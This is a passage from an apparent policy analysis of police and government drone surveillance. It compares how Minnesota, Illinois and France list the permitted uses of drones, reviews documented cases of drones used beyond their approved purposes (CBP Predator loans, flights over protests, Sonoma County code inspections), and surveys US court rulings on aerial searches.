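| Reasonable suspicion of a crime | 185 | 257 | 353 | 398 | 1,010 | – |
| Crash reconstruction | 39 | 280 | 488 | 603 | 578 | – |
| Public event with heightened risk | 12 | 20 | 47 | 65 | 228 | – |
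| Disaster | 27 | 45 | 44 | 61 | 125 | – |
| Threat assessment before an event | 6 | 33 | 27 | 47 | 115 | – |
| Request from another government body | 41 | 76 | 64 | 126 | 93 | – |
| Terrorist threat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 7 | – |
| Total reported | 1,171 | 2,265 | 3,076 | 4,326 | 6,603 | 9,080 |

The 2025 rows are blank because legislators changed the list of reasons on July 1, so that year's flights are recorded under two sets of codes. The counts by reason for 2020 and 2022 add up to slightly less than the totals. The BCA later raised its figures for 2021 and 2023 to 2,336 and 4,400, probably because some agencies reported late.

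Flights rose 675% in five years. Most of the increase came from agencies flying more often, since the number of reporting agencies rose only from 93 to 135. Training accounted for 41% of the growth between 2020 and 2024, emergencies for 25%, reasonable suspicion for 15% and crash reconstruction for 10%. The State Patrol made most of the crash reconstruction flights.

Reasonable suspicion accounted for 28% of non-training flights in 2020, 17% in 2023 and 26% in 2024. That share should have grown if police were drifting from emergencies toward minor crime. The share for emergencies fell from 53% to 44% over the same period, mostly because crash reconstruction grew from almost nothing.

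Flights on reasonable suspicion rose two and a half times in 2024. One suburb, Brooklyn Park, accounted for a quarter of the increase, going from 13 such flights to 166. Part of the increase may be an error. The Ramsey County sheriff's office reported 37 flights on suspicion in 2022, none in 2023 and 69 in 2024, while its crash reconstructions went from 4 to 77 to none. Somebody probably entered the wrong code in 2023. Even with that corrected, the statewide number would have more than doubled.

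In 2025 the growth came largely from DFR programs. Rochester went from 97 flights to 1,009 after its council approved two permanently docked drones. Minnetonka, which reported no flights for 2024, launched the state's first DFR program in August 2025 and reported 611 flights. Together the two cities account for about 61% of the state's increase. Nearly half of Rochester's flights were based on reasonable suspicion, so that category went from 41 flights to almost 500 in one city.

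The next report will probably show a much larger rise. St. Paul's new program made 472 flights in its first four weeks in June 2026, compared with 276 by the city's police in all of 2024. At that pace, the program would make about 6,000 flights a year, or two-thirds of the state's total for 2025.

By the test for mission creep, nearly all of this is volume growth. But the reports could hardly show anything else, because the BCA's list of reasons has nine codes and no "other" code, so every flight that an agency reports appears under an authorized use. Public Record Media, a nonprofit in St. Paul, has pointed out that the state data give few specifics about individual flights. An agency that flew for a reason outside the list would have to pick the nearest code, and nobody reading the report could tell.

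The cost figures are less useful than they look. Spending fell by a third in 2025, to $1.31 million, while flights rose 38%, and DroneXL concludes that drones have become cheap enough to be routine. That may be right, but more than a fifth of the state total in 2024 was the $418,000 that the BCA itself spent on a program that flew 20 times. Rochester reported spending about $51,000 in 2025, although its contract with Axon is worth $467,290, almost all of it covered by a Mayo Clinic grant. Either most of the contract's cost falls in other years or the department left out the grant.

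### A rule that police rarely need

The statute requires a warrant by default, but police hardly ever seek one. Unicorn Riot's *Despite Widespread Mistrust, Minneapolis PD to Fly Surveillance Drones* counted five drone warrants sought in 2021 and more than 2,200 flights without one. In 2024, police sought three warrants and judges granted them all, according to the Minnesota Judicial Branch's 2025 report to the legislature. The following year's report, *Report to Legislature by the State Court Administrator* (2026), recorded six applications, or one for about every 1,500 flights without a warrant.

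Judges refused three of the six. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that judges are willing to refuse, so the fact that police can usually avoid asking them matters more.

Police can follow the law and still get few warrants. Training flights and searches after a tornado don't need a judge's approval, and a warrant would come too late for a fight in progress. Even the ACLU's national position, as Life Safety Alliance quotes it, accepts drones where there are "specific and articulable grounds" to expect evidence of a crime, a standard close to Minnesota's reasonable-suspicion exception.

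How police apply the exceptions matters more. MPR News' *State data shows a rise in police use of drones* (2026) is an interview with Nikki Davidson, a data journalist who looked through Duluth's public flight records. Duluth's police told her that reasonable suspicion means more than a hunch, and that they rely on information from 911 callers, officers or other witnesses. The calls she found under reasonable suspicion included a disturbance, shoplifting and the theft of an e-bike.

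The most detailed evidence comes from police reports that Public Record Media obtained from three cities. In *Records*, Kaszuba describes an Eagan police drone hovering outside a Kohl's store while officers waited for suspected shoplifters, and another searching for someone who had stolen a $2.99 can of bean dip. The text of the law allows both flights because shoplifting is a crime and a parking lot is a public area.

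In August 2021, Eagan officers looking for a burglary suspect flew a drone into a second-floor apartment and moved it from room to room until a woman came out of a closet. Police cited the reasonable-suspicion exception, but on a plain reading it doesn't cover the flight, because an apartment isn't a public area. They may have had another basis, such as a danger to somebody inside. If they relied on suspicion alone, this was mission creep in the strict sense, although Kaszuba describes such flights as legal.

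Rochester's police stretched a different exception, which allows "a threat assessment in anticipation of a specific event". They used it to look for a suicidal person in the woods who might have had a rifle, to follow a homicide suspect fleeing on foot, and to approach a house after a 911 hang-up call, which they could not have anticipated. They could probably have flown some of these flights legally under the emergency exception, but mislabeling them makes the state's count less reliable. Rochester made 15 of the 27 threat-assessment flights reported statewide in 2022. In 2025 it reported about 135, more than all Minnesota agencies together had reported the year before.

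Agencies also seem to count flights differently. Eagan's police made 15 flights in September 2021 during a standoff with a man who had poured gasoline in his home and threatened to burn it down. Eagan reported only three emergency flights for all of 2021, so it must have counted the standoff as one use or filed it under another reason. Edina's police had reported 23 flights on suspicion to the state for 2021, but gave Public Record Media results for 13, one of which led to an arrest.

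### The 2025 rewrite

Police agencies, including the Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension (BCA), which compiles the annual reports, asked the legislature for more exceptions in 2025. The BCA's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Authorized Use* proposes letting police fly drones when a suspect is fleeing or might flee, on the ground that this would make pursuits safer for suspects, bystanders and officers.

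*Bill Summary H.F. 1396* (Diebel, 2025) lists five proposed additions to the permitted uses: evidence about to be destroyed, fleeing suspects, escaped inmates, private areas with the occupant's consent, and missing persons. The law that took effect on July 1, 2025 omits fleeing suspects and escaped inmates. It allows police to document evidence at imminent risk of destruction and to join an active search for a missing person. They may also fly over private land with written consent, but only for training or public relations.

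A Minnesota House of Representatives comparison of rival texts shows that one version would have let police fly "to preserve or protect evidence", while the other said "document". The second version, which became law, is narrower because "protect" could cover guarding a place for hours in case somebody tampered with it.

This is a fairly careful form of approved expansion. The missing-person exception probably changed little in practice, since many such searches already counted as emergencies. But there had been real doubt about whether these searches needed a warrant, which the exception settled. One of the three warrants judges granted in 2024 was for a missing person.

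The legislature's decision to leave fleeing suspects off the list may also have changed little. Rochester's police had already followed one under the heading of a threat assessment, and someone running from a crime will usually give police reasonable suspicion. So a legislature can refuse to list a use and still allow it through a broad exception.

Legislators also failed to update a cross-reference elsewhere in the statute. The provision on sharing footage with a government body that requested a flight still refers to the ninth exception, which now covers training, even though requests from government bodies have moved to the tenth.

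### Illinois after Highland Park

Like Minnesota's law, Illinois's Freedom from Drone Surveillance Act, which took effect in 2014, prohibits police from gathering information with a drone unless an exception applies. The early exceptions let police fly with a warrant, to counter a terrorist threat, to find a missing person, and to photograph crime scenes and crashes. Police could also fly when swift action was needed to prevent imminent harm to life, the escape of a suspect or the destruction of evidence. Such a flight could last up to 48 hours, and the police chief had to report it to the county prosecutor within 24 hours. Minnesota police do not have to report a flight to anyone outside the department that quickly.

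Illinois's list of permitted uses did not include watching crowds. In 2018 legislators considered letting police fly drones over large gatherings, and the ACLU of Illinois objected that this would include protests. The proposal did not become law.

On July 4, 2022, a gunman on a rooftop in Highland Park, a suburb of Chicago, fired on an Independence Day parade and killed seven people. Supporters of changing the law argued that a drone might have spotted him. In June 2023 Illinois enacted an amendment that lets police use drones at parades, races, concerts and food festivals. It came with conditions:

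- A state or local government body must host the event, which must be outdoors, open to the public and above a minimum size.
- Police must post notice of the drones at the event at least 24 hours ahead.
- The permitted tasks are about safety, such as watching the size and movement of the crowd or finding a breach of the event space.
- Political protests, marches and demonstrations do not count as events.

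Excluding protests addresses the main objection to the 2018 proposal. The argument from Highland Park is also reasonable, because a drone over a parade route can show rooftops that officers on the street cannot see, though nobody can know whether a pilot would have noticed the gunman in time.

Beyond responding to the shooting, the same amendment let police send drones to dispatched calls for service if their sole purpose is to find victims, help with immediate health or safety needs, or coordinate emergency vehicles. It also let police use drones to inspect public buildings and give public relations demonstrations. The parade shooting does little to justify roof inspections by drone, though few people would object to them.

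Illinois's rule on calls for service is much narrower than Minnesota's. It would not cover a drone search for someone who stole an e-bike, because nobody needs medical help. An Illinois department would have to use another exception, such as the one for imminent escape, and then report the flight to the prosecutor. Illinois authorized DFR for specific purposes, while Minnesota's DFR programs grew mostly under exceptions that legislators wrote before the state had such programs.

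### France: flights first, then a law

In the spring of 2020, before France had a list of permitted uses, Paris police flew camera drones to find people breaking the lockdown. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights association, and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, sued. The government replied that the drones flew at 80 to 100 meters with a wide-angle lens and no memory card, so police could not identify anyone.

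On May 18, 2020, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ordered the flights to stop. It reasoned that the drones were capable of collecting personal data because they had a zoom lens and could fly lower, so the state needed a legal text to use them. The police could resume the flights only if the state adopted a regulation after an opinion from the data protection authority, the CNIL, or if a technical change made it impossible to identify people.

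The police added software that blurred people in the drone images and kept flying over demonstrations. On December 22, 2020, the Conseil d'État ordered them to stop these flights too, because the drones still collected clear images before the software blurred them.

In January 2021 the CNIL formally reprimanded the interior ministry, which it cannot fine, and ordered it to stop flying camera drones until a law allowed them. Its investigation found that police had used drones well beyond lockdown enforcement, including to monitor demonstrations, conduct surveillance before arrests and combat dangerous street riding. As with Baltimore's 2016 flights, there was no approved purpose to exceed. Calling this mission creep would understate the problem, because the first flight was already unlawful.

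Parliament then wrote a list of permitted uses, but the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck it down on May 20, 2021. The council accepted that police might need drones. It objected that the law allowed drones for any offense, including minor ones, set no maximum length for an authorization and did not limit the area police could film.

The second attempt, a law of January 24, 2022, survived for the most part. It lists six purposes:

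1. preventing attacks on people and property in places especially exposed to crime
2. keeping order at gatherings that are likely to cause serious disturbances
3. preventing terrorism
4. managing traffic
5. watching borders for illegal crossings
6. rescuing people

A prefect, the state's local representative, must approve flights in writing for a defined area. An approval lasts at most three months, or for a gathering, only as long as the gathering. The council removed two parts of this law as well, one that would have let municipal police use drones and one that would have let police fly for a few hours in an emergency without authorization. The council also required prefects to make sure that police had no less intrusive means.

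Flights under this law began only after a decree of April 19, 2023 set the rules for handling data. In May, the Conseil d'État refused to suspend the decree, so opponents challenged the prefects' individual authorizations instead. Local courts rejected some of these challenges and accepted others. In July 2023, the administrative court in Pau suspended an authorization for drones along part of the Spanish border. Each case covers one place and a few weeks, so a judge can examine the actual need for drones there. But a prefect can publish an order shortly before a demonstration, leaving lawyers only hours to contest it.

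In May 2023, a month after the decree, Parliament's law for the Paris Olympics allowed a trial of software that analyzes video, including drone footage, to detect events such as abnormal crowd movements. Facial recognition remained prohibited. The permitted purposes of drone flights had not changed, but police could now do more with the images.

### What a list gains

| | Minnesota | Illinois | France |
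|---|---|---|---|
| Who outside the police reviews a flight | Nobody, unless police need a warrant | A prosecutor, after some urgent flights | A prefect, beforehand |
| Protests | Allowed under any exception that applies | Excluded from the events exception | Allowed if serious disorder is likely |
| Ordinary limit on keeping video | 7 days | 24 hours for events, 30 days for most other uses | 7 days |
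| Public record | Yearly count by agency and reason | Yearly reports to a state agency | Prefects' orders |

Legislators in all three places widened what police may do, but legislators or judges also refused some requests. Minnesota left fleeing suspects and escaped inmates off its list, Illinois rejected crowd surveillance in 2018, and French judges kept municipal police from using drones. These refusals are the best evidence that a statutory list restrains police departments, which could add uses without outside approval if they wrote their own policies.

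When legislators decide whether to add permitted uses, the public gets at least formal notice. In Illinois, anyone could read the bill on public events before it passed. Two expansions elsewhere, Baltimore's supplemental requests and San Francisco's patrol flights, became public only after police had begun them. But few people read bills, and DroneXL noticed no local coverage of Minnesota's 2025 changes. One version of the new wording was on page 100 of a larger bill.

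The conditions are a more solid gain. Illinois police gained permission to monitor parades from the air, but not protests, and France's second law was considerably tighter than the one the Constitutional Council had rejected. In France, a prefect rather than the police now decides whether a flight is necessary, although a prefect answers to the government and is a weaker check than a judge.

Illinois also collects such data in yearly reports, although DroneXL calls Minnesota the only state that does. Minnesota's record is still unusually good. Anyone could use it to find Brooklyn Park's jump, Rochester's odd use of threat assessments and the three refused warrants. Its main weakness is that police choose the code for each flight and nobody checks it. The statute already requires a factual basis for each flight, so the state could compare a random sample of, say, 200 flights a year with the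 case files to estimate fairly well how often the code was wrong.

How well a list limits police also depends on how its items are worded. Illinois allows drones on emergency calls only to help people, and a reader can tell whether a flight qualifies. Minnesota's exception for "reasonable suspicion" sets how strong the evidence must be but not how serious the crime must be, so it covers minor thefts as well as murder. Legislators probably could not exclude minor thefts without naming a class of crimes.

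### Why the comparison can't show cause

Minnesota's police drone flights grew nearly eightfold under its law, but nobody knows how many there would have been without it. The growth therefore doesn't support DroneXL's claim that transparency "didn't slow adoption one bit". According to Life Safety Alliance, the number of US police and sheriff's departments with drones rose about 36%, from about 1,100 in March 2020 to more than 1,500 in December 2024. The number of Minnesota agencies reporting rose 28% between 2020 and 2024. The two counts use different methods, and the gap between them is too small to show an effect in either direction.

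The three places also differ in too many other ways for us to tell how much the list itself mattered. France has national police forces and a court that can block a law before it takes effect. Illinois amended its act after a mass shooting, France wrote its law after losing in court, and Minnesota's changes followed requests from police. Three cases are too few to separate these explanations. The sample is also biased, since legislatures that write such lists probably worry more about surveillance to begin with.

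Minnesota might offer a better test, because agencies report the date of every flight and the list changed on July 1, 2025, so the months before and after can be compared. But Rochester's council approved its DFR contract that same month and Minnetonka's program started in August, so any jump in the second half of the year could come from the new drones or the new law. Comparing only agencies without a DFR program would help separate the two.

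Local governments also decide whether to adopt drone programs that state law allows, and two Minnesota cities under the same statute decided differently. In November 2025 Brooklyn Park approved a $4.6 million program with the drone maker Skydio. In July 2026 the Minneapolis City Council rejected a contract with the same company for a DFR pilot that state law would have allowed.

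## Reported cases of aircraft used by other agencies or for other purposes

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the federal border agency, flew Predator drones 11 times between 2010 and 2012 for Minnesota's criminal investigators, its natural resources department and a drug task force, according to EFF's *Customs Border Protection Drone Flights on Behalf of Other Agencies* (2014). These flights began ten years before Minnesota's legislature listed the permitted uses of police drones, which are much smaller than Predators.

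Policies and statutes mostly govern what a department does with its own aircraft, so they may not cover one agency borrowing another's drone or viewing its recordings. The public usually learns of these uses one case at a time, when reporters, lawyers or hobbyists who track aircraft uncover them.

### Border drones on loan

Congress first authorized CBP to buy unarmed Predators in 2005, and the agency used them to look for smugglers and people crossing the border illegally. In June 2011 a North Dakota sheriff, Kelly Janke, went to a family farm with a warrant to look for six missing cows. He said three men with rifles chased him off. Janke called in a SWAT team, a bomb squad and one of CBP's Predators, which located the men the next morning and showed they were unarmed. Police then moved in and made the first known arrests of US citizens with a Predator's help, as Bennett reported in *Domestic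 law enforcement using surveillance drones*. Local police said they had used two Predators for at least two dozen flights since that June.

Knowing that the men had put down their rifles made a shootout less likely, so it is hard to object to the flight itself. But it is unclear whether anyone outside CBP had agreed to such flights. CBP officials pointed to their budget requests to Congress, which listed "interior law enforcement support" as part of the mission. Jane Harman, who had chaired the House subcommittee on homeland security intelligence, said nobody had ever discussed using Predators to help local police serve warrants. She had some reason to think Congress would have wanted to be asked, because in 2008 and 2010 it had blocked a proposal to use military satellite images in domestic terrorism investigations.

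The Predator drones used at the farm were on loan, and a broadly worded mandate made the loan defensible. These uses were authorized if a phrase in a budget request counts as approval; otherwise, they were mission creep in the strict sense.

EFF sued for the flight records. CBP first said its list of flights for other agencies was complete, but in December 2013, shortly before a court hearing, it announced that it had "discovered" more.

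| Flights for other agencies | First list | Corrected list |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 23 | 76 |
| 2011 | 229 | 311 |
| 2012 | 246 | 300 |
| Total | 498 | 687 |

The corrected list shows a larger program that grew more slowly. Flights for others rose fourfold in two years, with all of the growth in 2011, compared with an almost elevenfold rise on the first list.

Flights for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the Coast Guard, the Drug Enforcement Administration and a Caribbean operation made up 485 of the 687 on the list, or 71%. Much of that work was probably close to CBP's own. Another 92 flights, or 13%, were for state and local agencies, and Harman's objection fits these best. CBP withheld the names of many of the sheriffs and police departments, arguing that disclosure would impede investigations.

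*CBP's Use of Unmanned Aircraft Systems in the Nation's Border Security* (2012), by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, helps explain why other agencies could borrow CBP's drones so easily. CBP's seven drones were flying only 37% of the minimum hours that their contract specifications implied, so they had spare capacity. Other agencies had no formal way to request a flight, and a regional director of air operations usually decided on their requests. Most borrowers had no agreement to reimburse CBP.

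The inspectors were worried about poor planning, not about the mission. They recommended a request procedure and reimbursement, which would have made lending more orderly and perhaps more common. CBP accepted all the recommendations and said it already had "flexible and responsive procedures". The inspectors also described loans that few people would mind, in which CBP supplied video of flooded rivers and levees, and radar maps that showed the National Guard where to send sandbags.

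Borrowers' and lenders' records do not match. The corrected list has 125 flights for the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the US Marshals, all part of the Justice Department. But an official report from about the same time said Justice Department agencies had used CBP's drones only twice, according to Reason's *Government Understating How Often Agencies Borrow Predator Drones From Border Patrol*. The report may have used a narrower definition, but it would have to be very narrow to explain a gap that large.

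CBP still flies drones for other agencies. Logs for March 2024 to March 2025 show at least 50 drone flights in support of ICE, 404 Media reported in *CBP Flew Drones to Help ICE 50 Times in Last Year*. EFF's general counsel, Jennifer Lynch, told the outlet that the program had "expanded exponentially" since EFF first reported on it. The ICE figures don't support that, because CBP flew 95 times for ICE in 2011 and 76 times in 2012. Flights for other agencies may have grown faster.

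### Aircraft over protests

In the spring of 2015, FBI planes circled over Baltimore during the protests and rioting that followed the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man who was fatally injured in police custody. Residents noticed the planes and asked whose they were. The FBI said the city's police had requested the planes to help officers respond to crime, and that it was not monitoring lawful protest. It later released the footage after the ACLU filed a records request. As in North Dakota, local police used federal aircraft, so the city did not have to buy or approve anything.

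The flights in 2020 were on a much larger scale. After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, DHS flew helicopters, planes and drones that it normally used to patrol the border over protests in 15 cities, including New York, Philadelphia and Dayton, Ohio. CBP's own data showed at least 270 hours of surveillance, according to a New York Times article that The Irish Times reprinted as *Concern grows over extent of monitoring of protests in US cities*. The Hill's *Trump admin used drones, helicopters to surveil George Floyd protests* confirmed the data.

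CBP officials denied misusing the fleet to invade privacy or intimidate protesters. "We believe in peaceful protests," said David Fulcher, a deputy director of air operations. He may well have been sincere, but his statement doesn't explain which approved purpose covered filming a demonstration in Dayton, hundreds of miles from Mexico.

The US Marshals, whose usual work includes hunting fugitives, also flew drones over the protests in Washington, The Intercept (2021) reported. The California Highway Patrol, best known for traffic enforcement, logged protest flights in 25 cities and counties. Some log entries read "Patrol for Protests". According to ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Investigation Uncovers Footage from Widespread Aerial Surveillance of Racial Justice Protests*, the cameras at times lingered on people speaking at vigils or handing out water. The pilots had little reason to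 zoom in on individuals if they were only managing traffic around the crowds.

In June 2025, CBP flew two Predators over Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. The first flights had no callsign, which made them harder to identify, but flight trackers recognized them from flight data and air traffic radio. CBP then acknowledged the flights for the first time, according to 404 Media's *CBP Confirms It Is Flying Predator Drones Above Los Angeles*. The flights continued for at least four more days, according to palabra's *Predator drones shift from border patrol to protest surveillance*.

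CBP told the defense news site TWZ that the drones were supporting ICE and providing "officer safety surveillance when requested by officers". It added that its air branch "is not engaged in the surveillance of First Amendment activities", meaning protest and speech. Both statements may accurately describe CBP's purpose, but a drone protecting officers at a protest has to film the people around them, so it would have filmed protesters too. Senator Markey's office published a letter warning that DHS could run facial recognition on such video, though DHS is not known to have done so.

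These uses mostly came about through a broad mandate to support other law enforcement, which covers protests as well as smugglers' tunnels. New York's police had a firmer basis for their own protest flights because their policy already listed crowd monitoring.

### Sonoma County's inspectors

Sonoma County, north of San Francisco, has the best-documented case of a drone program that moved into building and zoning enforcement. The inspectors are not police, but they can fine people, put liens on their property and apply for warrants. Most of the evidence comes from the plaintiffs' filing in a lawsuit, the ACLU of Northern California's *Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (2025). The county denied the allegations, though many of them rest on its own flight log and emails.

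In May 2019 the county's Fish and Wildlife Commission approved a grant for drones to find unpermitted cannabis. The inspectors wrote in their application that they would concentrate on "remote cultivation sites". Flights began that September, and the log recorded a reason for each one.

| Year | Cannabis flights | Other flights | Share for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (from September) | 19 | 4 | 17% |
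| 2020 | 138 | 20 | 13% |
| 2021 | 153 | 17 | 10% |
| 2022 | 95 | 4 | 4% |
| 2023 | 94 | 39 | 29% |
| 2024 (to mid-October) | 62 | 53 | 46% |

The other reasons included unpermitted construction, zoning, grading, junkyards and, in 2021, a homeless camp. The plaintiffs wrote that these flights had increased every year since 2019, but their own table contradicts that. It shows that other uses were a small and shrinking share until 2022, then jumped.

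The jump followed a change in the rules. The department's 2019 policy required a complaint about a property before inspectors could fly, and allowed drones only when other means were unavailable or less effective. Pilots were also supposed to focus mainly on open land. On November 18, 2022, the department's director, Tennis Wick, approved a version that dropped those limits and allowed "discretionary proactive investigations". Staff had considered adding a ban on filming private areas without a warrant, similar to the sheriff's rule. Jesse Cablk, the supervisor who flew most often, advised against it because "we do look at residences, yards, enclosures, sheds, greenhouses".

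Nick Hidalgo, one of the ACLU's lawyers, gave a different explanation in Reason's *California county used drones to spy on homes* (2026). He said the county had largely shut down cannabis growing, so inspectors had no reason left to fly and found new ones. The numbers only partly support him. Inspectors flew almost exactly as often for cannabis in 2023 as in 2022, so the other flights did not replace cannabis flights. But more than 70% of the 2023 cannabis flights found no violation, so inspectors were running out of illegal cannabis to find when the new policy let them look for other violations.

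The places they watched also differed from those described in the application. About 59% of the flights were within a mile of a city, and three-quarters targeted residential property. One was over the farm of Nichola Schmitz, who is deaf and learned about the drone only when a worker pointed it out. Inspectors cited her for grading and for a cabin that her father had built in 1981. She asked the county whether a neighbor had flown the drone and got no answer. The following year an inspector told her that the county had made one flight, from the public right of way and according to policy. The plaintiffs say the photographs' metadata show that the drone left the right of way.

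The county was guarded with reporters too. The month Wick approved the new policy, the Santa Rosa Press Democrat asked whether inspectors used drones to look for code violations. The department replied that its staff "uses all tools legally available to them". The department had not posted the drone policy on its website, although it posted many others.

In its *Answer to Complaint* (2025), the county denied every allegation and said that its staff had acted lawfully and in good faith, relying on earlier court decisions. It could also have argued that inspectors always had the job of enforcing the building code and that drones are only another way to do it. San Francisco's police say much the same about patrol. But the county obtained the money for cannabis enforcement and widened the drones' use in a policy that residents couldn't read. Nobody outside the department could see the expansion,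 so it was unapproved, and the post-2022 flights look like mission creep in the strict sense. The 45 earlier flights for other reasons are less clear cases, because the 2019 policy allowed inspectors to follow up complaints about code violations.

The county paused the program during settlement talks, according to High Times' *Sonoma County Drone Surveillance* (2026). It settled on September 2, 2026, paying each of the three plaintiffs $50,000 and admitting no liability. SecurityInfoWatch's *ACLU Settlement Curbs Code Enforcement Drone Surveillance in California* sets out the main terms:

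- Inspectors need a warrant or a resident's consent to film a home or the area around it, except in emergencies.
- They may still film open fields without either.
- They must tell residents when a drone has or may have filmed their property.
- The county must delete images within 30 days unless an investigation or another law requires them.
- The department must bring a new drone policy to the elected Board of Supervisors, which it expects to do in 2027.

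The program can continue, and elected officials will now vote on its purposes. The board's chair, Rebecca Hermosillo, said she understood why inspectors of remote properties had started using drones, but added, "We need guardrails for this."

Officials elsewhere have used drones for similar enforcement, including in a Michigan zoning dispute that reached the state's supreme court. Bilyk (2026) reported in *Landowners’ lawsuit deal ends Humboldt County drone-and-fine marijuana code enforcement* that Humboldt County, farther up the California coast, also agreed in September 2026 to shelve drone searches for cannabis. That lawsuit is not evidence of mission creep, because Humboldt's drones were meant to find cannabis, and people also sue over approved surveillance that harms them.

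### Reusing and sharing the video

Agencies can also use footage from another agency's flights without flying again. In 2020 DHS fed its protest footage into a network called "Big Pipe", which other federal agencies and local police could open for later investigations. The network may keep data for up to five years, according to Privacy International's *US Department of Homeland Security deployed aerial surveillance during BLM protests*. Several years earlier, CBP had said that it kept drone data unconnected to an investigation for no more than 30 days. The two periods may apply to different systems, but someone who relied on the 30-day limit would not have expected data to be kept for up to five years.

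Senior CBP officials described the network to the New York Times, so its existence is not in doubt. However, the newspaper's report gives no example of a local department using its access to search the protest video. Mission creep here would come from the reuse of stored data. Video from a flight that CBP justified as protection for officers on one evening could become evidence in an unrelated case years later.

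In Sonoma County, inspectors also put what they had seen from the air into applications for inspection warrants, often describing it only as "aerial imagery", and asked judges to let police come along on the inspections. The county's lawyers asked the inspectors to fly over one property for a case of their own. Under the settlement, the county cannot refer a misdemeanor to the district attorney on drone evidence alone unless it had a warrant or an exception applied. It also agreed not to share images of homes with third parties unless the law requires it.

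Clear cases of a city police department sharing its drone video with another agency are harder to find. Such sharing could be common or very rare, and a department might not know about it, as happened with Chula Vista's license plate data. People in the video would have no way to know, and most departments don't publish records of who opened a file.

### Why the cases give no rate

These cases show that aircraft approved for one purpose have been used for others, in several kinds of agency and in several ways. They can't show how common this is, because each case became known for reasons largely unrelated to how typical it was.

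| Case | Other use began | Public learned of it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border drones for other agencies | 2010 or earlier | 2011, with counts in 2013 and 2014 | Interviews with police, then a records lawsuit |
| FBI planes over Baltimore | 2015 | Within days | Residents saw the planes |
| DHS flights over protests | 2020 | Within weeks | The New York Times obtained agency data |
| Predators over Los Angeles | 2025 | Within days | Hobbyists and reporters tracked them |
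| Sonoma's building and zoning flights | 2019 | Mostly in 2025 | Records requests and a lawsuit |

Flights by large aircraft over big crowds become public quickly, because thousands of people are outside and some of them track planes. A small drone over one farm can go unexplained for years, and reuse of stored video may never become public. The known cases therefore overrepresent protests. They also overrepresent the years before 2025, because records from 2025 and 2026 are only starting to come out.

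Reported cases also depend on lawyers. The ACLU of Northern California brought the Sonoma case and published the Highway Patrol footage, and EFF, also based in San Francisco, obtained the border agency's logs. A county in a state with weaker records laws and no such group nearby could do what Sonoma did without anyone reporting it.

The number of known cases is a poor guide to how common unapproved expansion is. Suppose outsiders have uncovered 10 departments that expanded their use of drones without approval, among roughly 1,500 that have drones. If 1% of departments had done so, there would be 15, and outsiders would have found two-thirds of them. If half had, there would be 750, and outsiders would have found one in 75. The 10 cases are equally consistent with both rates, and nobody knows the chance of discovery well enough to choose between them.

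A real rate would require looking at programs before knowing whether anything had gone wrong:

1. Draw a random sample from a full list of programs. The FAA's waiver list could serve for DFR, though it includes fire services and leaves out departments that fly only ordinary drones.
2. Collect each policy with the dates it was in force and the body that approved it.
3. Pick flights at random and compare the stated reason with the dispatch record, the case file and the policy in force that day, noting any outside agency that asked for the flight.
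4. Check the access records to see who opened the video afterward and why.
5. Report programs with missing records as a separate group, because leaving them out would probably make the rate look too low.

The sample wouldn't have to be huge. If 20 of 100 programs had an unapproved expansion, the standard error would be √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 12% and 28%. If reviewers found no unapproved expansions in 100 programs, they could be about 95% confident that the true share was below 3%, which would be a strong result for the police.

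Getting the files is harder. Reviewers would need the power to demand them and a deadline for police to respond, since New York's police were slow to hand theirs over even to the city's Inspector General. A single program's log can show only how often that program flew for other purposes. In Sonoma, 137 of 698 flights, or about 20%, were for other reasons. The county must now send its logs to the ACLU's lawyers every six months for two years, so the lawyers can check later flights against whatever policy the supervisors approve.

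## What US courts have decided

Sonoma County settled the lawsuit over its drone flights, so no judge decided whether they were legal. US judges who have ruled on police aircraft have mostly asked whether the surveillance was a search, and seldom whether police went beyond an approved purpose. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. Under a test that dates from *Katz v. United States* (1967), police conduct a search when they violate an expectation of privacy that a person holds and society accepts as reasonable. A program can therefore be unconstitutional even if a city approved it, and police can stray far from its approved purposes without conducting a search.

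### Flights over visible property

In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), police flew a plane 1,000 feet above a fenced backyard and saw marijuana plants. The yard was part of the curtilage, the area immediately around a home, which usually has almost as much legal protection as the house. The Supreme Court still ruled that this was not a search, because anyone flying over could have seen the plants. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States*, decided the same day, the Court allowed environmental inspectors to photograph a chemical plant from a plane, partly because a factory complex is less private than a home. Their camera was precise enough to show objects half an inch across. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), the Court allowed an officer to look into a partly open greenhouse behind a home from a helicopter at 400 feet.

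Kim argues in *Modern Drone Surveillance* that these cases assumed a brief pass at high altitude by an officer looking with the naked eye, whereas a police drone can hover at 100 feet with a zoom lens and come back day after day. Kim is right about drones, but the description of the cases fits *Ciraolo* better than the other two. The inspectors in *Dow* used a precision camera, and the helicopter in *Riley* circled at 400 feet, the normal ceiling for drones under FAA rules. Flying a drone over a yard at that height and filming what is in plain view is probably legal under *Riley* in most states. None of the three cases settles whether the drone may stay for an hour or return every afternoon.

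### From a beeper to phone records

None of those flights recorded people's movements. The Supreme Court addressed tracking in other cases, starting with *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which officers had used a radio beeper to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court found no search because anyone could have watched the car on public roads, but it added that "different constitutional principles" might apply if police ever adopted dragnet surveillance.

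In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that agents had conducted a search when they aimed a thermal imager at a house, because the device revealed something about the inside of the home that they could not have learned by looking. The case matters for police drones that carry thermal cameras. However, the Court limited its rule to technology that the public does not generally use, and thermal cameras are getting cheaper.

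In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a car for 28 days with a GPS device. The Court ruled against them because they had trespassed by attaching the device. That reasoning doesn't protect people whom police watch from a plane. But five justices wrote, in two opinions, that tracking someone for that long invades privacy even on public roads. Following a car for weeks had always been too expensive for police to do often, so people could reasonably expect not to be followed that way.

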